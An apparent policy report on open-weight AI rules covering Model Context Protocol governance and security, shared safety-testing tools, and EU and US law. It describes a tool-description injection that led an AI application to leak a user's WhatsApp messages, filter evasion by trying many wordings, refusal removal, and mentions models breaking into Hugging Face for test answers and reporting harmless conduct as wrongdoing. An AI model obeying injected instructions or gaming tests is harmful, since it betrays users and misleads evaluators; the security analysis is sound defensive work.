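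An accusation of self-interest is a reason to check a company's claims and ask whom its proposed rules would hurt, but it doesn't prove the claims false. All three of Amodei's measures would hinder Anthropic's competitors, but someone who sincerely held his fears would also propose them. Sacks himself conceded in March that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If they are, his complaint is that the company is wrong, and he has to answer its arguments about risk.

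A company's argument is more informative when it goes against the company's own interest. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would probably have increased Anthropic's sales, but Amodei opposed it, though only after public pressure to comment. Google and OpenAI endorsed competition that could reduce their income from closed models, but they gave up little by signing. The best evidence comes from people with nothing to sell. Government testers in Britain and the United States found that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended networks, which supports Amodei's concern. They also found that it was well behind the best closed models, which makes the concern less urgent for that model.

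On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers also raised concerns about the speed of AI development, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The 1,324 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Their petition was not about open weights, but it is hard to explain as one company's plan to hold back its rivals.

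### Common ground

Anthropic and Nvidia agree most clearly in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Both companies also accept that open models widen access and give customers more control, that developers cannot recall published weights, and that unlawful distillation calls for targeted measures. Nvidia says the world needs both open and closed models, and Anthropic's Amodei wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

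Both sides also want serious testing. The letter's signatories call for rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's Amodei wants the law to require tests before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported common standards. On 14 July he proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Google signed the letter less than two weeks later, so its leaders evidently saw no conflict between defending open weights and setting safety standards for frontier models.

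## How does shared code shape safety standards?

A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed could start with code that AI companies already share. Even companies that keep their best models closed publish a lot of other code, including programs that connect models to outside services, test their behavior and filter their output. When enough competitors build on the same code, it works as a standard whether or not an official body has approved it.

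Code usually becomes an official standard in stages. Other companies adopt it first, because it saves them work. They then worry about depending on a rival, so the creator hands it to a neutral foundation. Finally, a standards body adopts the text or a regulator refers to it. SPDX, a format for listing software components, went through all these stages. The Linux Foundation developed it, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2021, and that year the US Commerce Department accepted it for the component lists required by a presidential order on cybersecurity.

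The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, has completed the first two stages and begun the third.

### The Model Context Protocol

MCP is a set of rules for messages between AI applications and other software. To search a company's files, for example, an application sends a message to a small program called an MCP server, naming the tool to use and what to search for. The server runs the search and returns the result for the model to read. Without a shared protocol, connecting m applications to n services takes up to m × n separate connectors. A shared protocol reduces this to m + n, because each application and each service needs only its own. Ten applications and 200 services would need 210 pieces of software instead of up to 2,000.

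In December 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project counted 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the libraries programmers use to build with MCP. By July 2026 monthly downloads were close to half a billion, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same library each time they rebuild a program. Support from Anthropic's competitors is better evidence of MCP's success. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all work with it.

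The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes MCP as the "de facto standard" for communication among AI services. The guidance explains how to use MCP more safely but does not require anyone to use it.

### Who controls MCP?

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up the fund with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and others, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). *MCP Dev Summit 2026* (Ashley, 2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation had more than 170 member organisations by April 2026. Nalley, who chairs its board, works for AWS (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

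Joining the foundation does not give a company a vote on the Model Context Protocol. The board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. Under the protocol's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, not their employers. A group of core maintainers, including employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS, meets every two weeks to vote on proposals. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work at Anthropic. They can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers.

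Anthropic's staff therefore have the final say over a project that Anthropic has given away. The other maintainers cannot remove that power by themselves, because only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules. Any change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation company that hosts the project. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Soria Parra said that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance.

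The veto matters less because MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately. Contributors also keep the copyright in their work, so Anthropic cannot take the protocol back. If its staff abused their veto, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could start a rival version. That would be disruptive, since the owners of thousands of servers would have to choose between the two, but the possibility gives the lead maintainers a reason to compromise.

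### Security flaws and fixes

MCP became popular before it was secure. The first version didn't specify how a server should check who was calling it or what the caller was allowed to do. Later versions did, mostly by adopting OAuth, which lets a user give an application a limited pass, called a token, instead of a password. The table follows Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

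| Version | Change to the rules on access |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules, so each developer invented its own |
| March 2025 | Adopted a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tied tokens to a particular server, so that a malicious server cannot obtain one meant for another service |
| November 2025 | Recommended a new way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Required applications to check which login server had issued a response, and began to retire an older method of registration |

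A better specification protects only people who update their software. Dhamsania expects that servers from MCP's first year still rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. The NSA adds that many popular servers no longer have maintainers. It also complained in May 2026 that access checks remained optional, and that an approved server could often change what it did without the user approving it again.

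Researchers demonstrated that last problem by connecting an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server gave its tool a harmless description at installation, then later replaced it with one containing hidden instructions. The application followed them and handed over the user's messages, although nobody had broken into the WhatsApp server.

Some flaws have been easy to fix. Until version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, accepted messages from strangers that could make it run their code. Other flaws have led to arguments about who should fix them. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official libraries would run any command in a server's configuration, even a malicious one. It estimated that up to 200,000 servers were exposed. In its tests, it placed a harmless package in nine of 11 MCP registries and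 ran commands on six live services with paying customers. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Developers of some products built on the libraries, such as LiteLLM, issued their own fixes, but other products, including the coding tool Windsurf, still had no fix of their own when the article appeared.

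Anthropic's position is partly right. The feature exists to start a program on the user's own computer, and a software developer commenting on the article pointed out that an attacker who couldn't choose the starting command could put the malicious code in the program instead. A list of permitted commands would do little against malicious packages, but it could help where a stranger can type a command into the settings page of somebody else's website, another attack OX Security described. Anthropic's refusal left the developers of each product to solve that problem separately.

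A shared protocol can lead well-resourced teams to make the same mistake, even when they write their own code. For example, the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found servers built on the protocol MCP that would fetch any web address an AI agent gave them, without checking where it led. Whoever controlled the agent could use such a server to reach systems inside the organisation's network. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed a flaw of this type, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*. At JPMorgan, one tool checked addresses against an approved list, but the tool beside it did not. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers still have unresolved problems, including one for veterans' claims. He was looking for this flaw, so his reports do not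 show how common it is.

New versions can also create problems. Since July, each request has carried the tool's name in both the body and a header, so that security software can make decisions without reading the body. Akamai, which sells such software, warned that the two names might not match (SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026)). Security software could then approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server ran a dangerous one named in the body. A server can prevent this by comparing the names, but its developer has to remember to add that check.

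The maintainers do not expect MCP to solve all of this. Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said at the roundtable that no single protocol could. According to Ashley, the maintainers intend to leave identity systems and monitoring to other projects. MCP is still useful to those projects because it gives a company one place to see what its agents are doing and block actions it does not allow.

### Why publishing code is usually less dangerous than publishing weights

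Flaws in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly endanger its users, so they want the fixes. But an attacker running an open-weight model does not want better safeguards.

Code is also easier to recreate than model weights. A good team of programmers could write something like MCP in weeks, so withholding it would not hold criminals back for long, whereas very few organisations can train a frontier model. Publishing most code therefore adds little risk compared with publishing a frontier model's weights.

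Code can still make an attack easier. The person who broke into the South Korean banks reportedly used an open-source tool as well as a DeepSeek model. Developers can also use a realistic hacking test as training material by rewarding a model for passing it. Publishing such a test, or a program that directs a team of hacking agents, deserves more caution than publishing a message format.

### Shared safety tools

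AI developers, a government institute and several non-profits have published tools that test models, filter what they produce or protect their files.

| Tool | Publisher | Purpose | Some of its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI, 2024 | Runs tests on models | METR, Anthropic |
| Petri | Anthropic, 2025 | Looks for bad behaviour in simulated conversations | UK AISI |
| Llama Guard | Meta, 2023 | Labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe | Cloudflare |
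| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | Checks content against a written policy | Discord, as an early tester |
| Osprey | Discord and ROOST, 2025 | Finds abuse on online platforms and acts on it | Discord, Bluesky |
| Model signing | Open Source Security Foundation, 2025 | Shows who published a model and whether anyone has altered it | Nvidia |

Inspect provides a common format for tests. Each test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a scorer. The procedure can give the model a command line inside an isolated environment, or tools accessed through MCP. The common format lets one group run another group's test on a new model without rewriting the test. The non-profit METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect.

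Petri runs on top of Inspect. A researcher writes an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to test whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. Another model reads the conversation and scores it. In Anthropic's first trial, which used 111 instructions on 14 models, some models tried to report harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in sweets, as wrongdoing. UK AISI used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

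The classifiers Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight models. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise a fixed list of hazards, and recent versions use a list from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a platform's policy along with each post and reasons about whether the post breaks it. The platform can change its rules without retraining the model, but each decision takes more computing. OpenAI developed the model with ROOST, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox launched in 2025 to give smaller platforms free safety tools.

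Model signing lets people who download a model check whether anyone has altered its files since the publisher signed them. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint for each file, which changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. Downloaders can then recalculate the fingerprints and check the signature. This doesn't show whether the model is safe, because a person who has removed a model's refusals can sign the altered version under their own name.

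No major law or code of practice appears to require any of these tools by name. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should evaluate the models' dangers but can choose which software to use. Inspect has influence mainly because official testers use it. A developer that wants to know how its model will do in AISI's tests has a good reason to run the same software first.

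### Formal standards

The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It covers who is responsible for an organisation's AI work, how staff assess risks, what they record and how they correct problems. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it, as they did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate concerns the company's procedures and gives little information about how dangerous any particular model is.

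The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing more detailed standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee drafting them missed that date, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some late drafts skip the usual final vote.

In the United States, CAISI has so far tried to encourage standards rather than write binding ones. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, promises voluntary guidelines on AI agents, research on how agents can prove their identity, and support for community-led protocols. NIST worries that unless people trust agents and agents have common ways to work together, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" (NIST).

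| | MCP | ISO/IEC 42001 | European AI standards | CAISI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Core maintainers, subject to the lead maintainers' veto | National standards bodies, with one vote each | National standards bodies, with more votes for larger countries | Government staff, after public comment |
| Speed | Five versions in 21 months | About three years is typical for an ISO standard | Late against a two-year deadline | Began in 2026 |
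| Effect | Voluntary | Voluntary, with certification | Voluntary, but with a role in EU law | Voluntary |

MCP changed quickly, which helped it correct mistakes but made it hard to keep up with. The project has since slowed a little. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets two releases a year, starting on 30 March 2027, with planning eight months ahead and a final month in which the maintainers accept only critical fixes. Features now keep working for at least a year after the project announces their removal. Even so, MCP will change far more often than an ISO standard, so auditors and regulators that refer to it will have to specify a version and revisit that choice regularly.

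Formal standards bodies are slower partly because more people can object. An ISO draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. This gives countries without a large AI company a say that they do not have over MCP. But expert committees do much of the drafting, and a company can pay several employees to attend meetings for years, while a small charity or university may struggle to send one.

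Volunteers have a similar problem in open-source projects. MCP is open to anyone who earns a place, but several of its core maintainers work for the largest companies in the industry, which can pay them to work on it. Projects without such backing can be abandoned, like the servers in the NSA's guidance, or become easy targets for attackers. Before Andres Freund found the backdoor in xz, an attacker had spent about two years winning the trust of the overworked volunteer who maintained it. The US National Science Foundation now funds security work on open-source projects, including agent protocols, as part of the NIST initiative. Companies that depend on these projects have at least as much reason to pay for that work.

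### Can companies set their own tests?

Whoever writes a test decides what counts as bad behaviour. Anthropic chose Petri's first scenarios and scoring rules, and when it ran the trial, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied as the best-behaved models. That result may be fair, but readers have good reason to want someone else to check it.

Publishing the tool makes such a check possible. Outsiders can read the scenarios and scoring instructions, change them and rerun the test, which they cannot do with a company's private test. It helps even more when a government institute uses the tool with its own scenarios, or writes the tool itself, as UK AISI did with Inspect. But a developer can still publish excellent tests for the dangers it handles well and none for those it would rather not discuss, so independent testers still need money and access to look for the dangers left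 out.

Public tests also lose value as models learn them. If the questions and answers are online, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by remembering them. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it passes, without making it safer in situations the test does not cover. Similarly, an attacker can run a public filter such as Llama Guard at home, try thousands of wordings until one gets through, and then use that wording against a service that relies on the same filter.

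Test developers usually publish the software and keep the questions secret. MLCommons's safety benchmark AILuminate, for example, has a practice set for developers and a hidden set for official results. Petri's auditor instead improvises a new conversation each time, although tested models sometimes detect that the situation is artificial. Outsiders cannot tell whether hidden questions are any good. The answers also need protecting, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test answers.

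These replies justify sharing testing software, which lets more people find problems and makes results easier to compare, but not accepting a company's score on its own public test as proof of safety. A sensible rule would let developers use any tools for their own work and have independent testers choose the final questions.

### Standards for releasing weights

None of the adopted standards described here sets conditions for publishing a model's weights. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must assess the risks of its AI systems, so it should consider what could happen after a release, but the standard sets no level of danger at which it must withhold a model. The European standards mainly cover systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring. NIST's January 2025 draft guidance discusses open models and marginal risk, but it would be voluntary.

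Existing standards cover how to release a model more than whether to release it. A developer can sign its files, store them in a format that cannot run hidden code, and use the Open Source AI Definition or the Model Openness Framework to show how complete the release is. The developer could do all of this correctly and still release a model that helps people build weapons. The rules that would stop such a release are still proposals, or policies that companies write for themselves.

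## How does EU law treat open models?

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a model in the EU, but exempts open models from some of them. Like the standards adopted so far, it does not require developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The duties apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Uploading weights to a public platform such as Hugging Face counts as offering the model. The rules for models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

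The Act treats models and systems separately and has an open-source exemption for each. For example, Kimi K3's weights are a model, while a chatbot built on them is a system, as is a program that uses them to rank job applicants.

### Which duties fall away

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover systems for prohibited purposes, high-risk systems such as hiring software, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". The Act imposes few obligations on the remaining systems, such as spam filters, so their developers gain little from being exempt.

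The exemption for models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), is more useful. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

| Duty | Most models | Open models that qualify | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
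| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the reasoning behind these differences. An open release already gives people a good deal of information about the model, so some of the paperwork would add little. But the weights do not show what data the developer used to train the model, or whether it respected copyright holders who had refused permission, so the two duties about data remain.

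The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most advanced models that could spread widely through the EU. Transparency is a reason to excuse a developer from writing documents, but it does little to stop a criminal from misusing a downloaded model.

### Which licences and business models qualify

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture and information on how to use it, including its abilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the rules, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

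| | Compatible with the exemption | Disqualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Crediting the developer, sharing modified versions on the same terms, or proportionate limits on especially dangerous uses | Research-only use, a ban on redistribution, or extra permission for commercial users or services above a certain size |
| Income | Optional support or a paid premium version | Compulsory support, or offering the model only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site |
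| Personal data | Processing it only to keep the model secure | Requiring users' data for any other purpose |

A company can therefore give a model away and still earn money from related services. For example, OpenAI's sale of better closed models does not by itself disqualify gpt-oss.

The Commission's test is looser than the Open Source AI Definition in two ways. It does not require the training code or detailed information about the training data, so Mixtral could pass although it failed a draft of that definition. It also allows some safety restrictions, whereas the definition requires that the model be usable for any purpose. A developer could therefore call its model "free and open-source" under EU law even if the Open Source Initiative would reject the label.

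### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. Each weight takes about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

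Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained on about six trillion tokens, so C is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Many larger models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers C. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's R1, alarmed American competitors in 2025. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its C is therefore 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

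Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, also lowers the amount of computing counted toward the threshold. The developer has to include the computing that produced those answers, unless the answers are public, but can leave out the computing that trained the original model. The new model could therefore come close to a frontier model's abilities while staying well below the threshold.

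The Commission can deal with such cases by designating a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. It can also change the threshold, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says the Commission has a legal duty to keep it up to date.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to provide the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

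The Commission also says that "most advanced" is not a fixed level of ability. As closed models improve, the developer of an open model could more easily argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even if it is as dangerous as before. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate the model as one with systemic risk.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

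Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission applies this to modifications that use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing trained the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The modifier's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, but if the original had systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the extra safety duties.

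The Commission admits that few modifications are currently that large. This protects researchers and small companies, who could hardly fine-tune anything if each new version made them responsible for a whole model.

The one-third threshold also leaves out the modification that worries safety researchers most. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and thousands of models without their safeguards are already on Hugging Face, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Someone who publishes such a version may have greatly changed the model's systemic risk while using far less than a third of the original computing power. The Commission could still hold that person responsible, since the threshold is only indicative, but it has given people who modify models little reason to expect this.

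### Three models under the rules

| | Olmo 3 | Llama 3.1, largest version | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the licence qualify? | Yes | No | No |
| Estimated training operations | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Probably above 10²⁵ |
| Duties | Copyright policy and data summary | All | Probably all |
| When the duties start | On release | By 2 August 2027 | On release |

Olmo 3 is the simplest case because its Apache 2.0 licence meets the conditions and its training compute was well below the threshold. Ai2 already publishes the training data, so summarising it should be easy.

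Llama's licence doesn't qualify for the exemption because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, a condition that almost exactly matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The "Built with Llama" notice would be acceptable, and the acceptable-use policy might be if its limits are proportionate. Smaller Llama models under the same licence also lose the exemption. The largest Llama 3.1 model would have lost it anyway, since Meta trained its 405 billion weights on more than 15 trillion tokens. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for models it released before August 2025.

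Kimi K3's licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption because many companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot must therefore provide the documentation and appoint an EU representative even if K3 has no systemic risk. K3's size alone is not enough to determine whether it passed the training-compute threshold for systemic risk. If K3 used all 2.8 trillion weights for every token, it would reach the threshold after 600 billion tokens, a tenth of what Olmo 3 trained on, but if it used only a fiftieth of them, it would need about 30 trillion. A model this capable probably did pass the threshold, and the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk even if it did not.

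DeepSeek could be in a much better position than Moonshot. It released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, and the model's estimated training compute was below the threshold, so R1 could qualify for the exemption unless the Commission designated it.

### Lobbying and the Code of Practice

Companies tried to shape the exemption while the EU negotiated the Act in 2023. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and three other organisations asked for a guarantee that sharing AI components in a public repository would not by itself trigger the Act's duties. Mistral wanted the law to regulate products rather than the models they are built on. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models.

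The final Act gave open developers part of what they wanted, but kept binding duties for models with systemic risk. Less than three months after the political agreement, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and kept its best model closed. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because the rules had nearly been dropped over arguments about protecting open European companies. Mistral had a real interest in lighter rules for open models, but the same rules would also have helped its closed ones.

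The debate then moved to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 on how developers can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency commitments do not apply to open models without systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission may ask it for more information.

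OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. The split does not closely match which companies release open models. Mistral publishes weights and signed, and OpenAI signed days before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models.

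The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The developer of a closed model can meet much of it by monitoring how customers use the model. Özcan and colleagues observe that the code acknowledges how hard such monitoring is with open weights, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. The chapter also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Developers no longer have to protect the weights against theft once they publish them.

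Robustness to fine-tuning is the hardest of these demands to meet. Filtering the training data withstands fine-tuning better than trained refusals do, but no known safeguard withstands enough of it. A signatory is supposed to go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter therefore comes close to setting a condition for open release, although each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

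### The 2026 amendment and enforcement

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the exemption for open models. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, updated to 27 July, marks no changes to that article. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. An open-source licence does not exempt such a system, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited purposes.

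The European Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal discussions and use its formal powers where those are not enough.

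The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission did not name the companies. Most were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), and the requests dealt either with safety or with copyright and transparency.

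Developers of open models may well have been among those who received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the copyright requests covered the summary of training data, which open developers also have to publish. But the Commission has not publicly taken any formal measure against a named open model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the first test of the rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed.

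Open weights make testing easier, since the AI Office can download a model and test it without the developer's help, though it would still have to ask about the training data. Withdrawing an open model is much harder, because Moonshot, for example, could delete only its own copies of K3. A fine may also be difficult to collect from a developer with no office or customers in Europe, which is one reason the Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative. Qualifying open developers are exempt, even though they may be the hardest to reach.

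The office also has limited staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and funding of its work.

### Too broad or too uncertain?

People worried about safety object that the Act does not define when a model is too dangerous to publish. The Centre for Future Generations complains that developers make this decision without shared limits to follow. The objection is strongest for models below the threshold, because the Act does not require their developers to test them for misuse. Open models above the threshold carry the same duties as closed ones, so the problem there is more the vague standard for acceptable risk than the exemption.

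EuroProspects criticises the exemption for inviting openwashing. It reports that 97 per cent of Chinese open models use permissive licences but only 12 per cent disclose their basic training data, and describes this as a gap between practice and the legal definition. That goes too far, because the exemption does not require developers to publish their training data. They do have to publish a summary of it, so the figures may point to widespread breaches of that duty, though models released before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. A better objection is that the EU lets developers call a model open-source even when outsiders know little about its training data.

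Open developers complain that they cannot tell which rules apply to them. A community guide on Hugging Face, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), explains the full and partial exemptions for research and open-source models. A developer that adds a safety restriction to its licence must guess whether the Commission will find it proportionate. A volunteer project may have to work out who its "provider" is. Under the guidelines, this is usually the coordinator but sometimes the whole group. Large companies can hire lawyers to answer these questions. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which could exceed a small developer's yearly revenue.

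The Commission could address much of this complaint, without weakening the safety rules, by giving clearer examples. For instance, it could say whether common restrictions such as those in OpenRAIL licences are acceptable, and whether publishing a model with its refusals removed makes the publisher responsible for it. The Commission has already promised to revise its guidelines based on experience.

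### European money for open models

The EU also wants more open models of its own, and the Centre for Future Generations describes several programmes that could help. InvestAI aims to raise €200 billion for AI, and 19 "AI Factories" offer developers computing power. The OpenEuroLLM consortium is building models for European languages, and the Frontier AI Initiative is meant to produce an advanced European model. Only part of the funding for these programmes will go to open models.

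European developers are well behind the leaders. The centre estimates that the EU has 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75 per cent in the United States, and that Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind. It argues that adopting Chinese open models would replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. This is only partly true, because a downloaded copy of Qwen keeps working whatever Alibaba does.

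The centre wants public bodies, which spend about €2 trillion a year, to buy more from European developers of open models, except where a closed model is much better. Most of that money pays for things other than software, so the market for AI would be far smaller. Still, regular customers might help European developers more than a single grant would, because they would provide income after the first model was finished. The centre also complains that Europe spends heavily on computing and training but little on preparing for misuse. Hospitals and small companies in the EU will have to defend themselves against attackers using open models from anywhere, whether or not Europe builds its own.

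## How does US law treat open models?

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. American rules come from export regulations, court decisions on free speech and a few state laws, rather than from a single act for AI models like the EU's. California makes developers of the largest models disclose how they handle risks, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model before release, but none had become law by early December 2026.

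### Export controls and published technology

The Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or share it with foreigners inside the United States. Its regulations do not apply to "published" technology and software, which section 734.7(a) defines as anything available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, including files on a public website.

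If the Commerce Department placed a particular model under export control, its developer would need a licence to send the weights privately to a laboratory in Beijing, but could apparently post them on Hugging Face, where the same laboratory could download them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises American policy for this gap. The exemption for published material makes sense for textbooks and research papers, since the government gains nothing by controlling what anyone can look up, but it does not help decide what a developer should publish in the first place. It also favours the least cautious kind of release. If a developer lets only approved researchers download a model and forbids them to pass it on, the weights are probably not "published", and the exemption does not apply.

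A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first export rule written for model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. A single company could therefore have freed more closed models from control by publishing a stronger open model.

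The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2026, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) still listed formal repeal as planned for the end of September.

In June 2026 Commerce tried a more direct method with the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the letter, using a model on Anthropic's computers counted as an export, even though the customer never receives the weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The law firm warns that the precedent could reach far beyond one or two developers.

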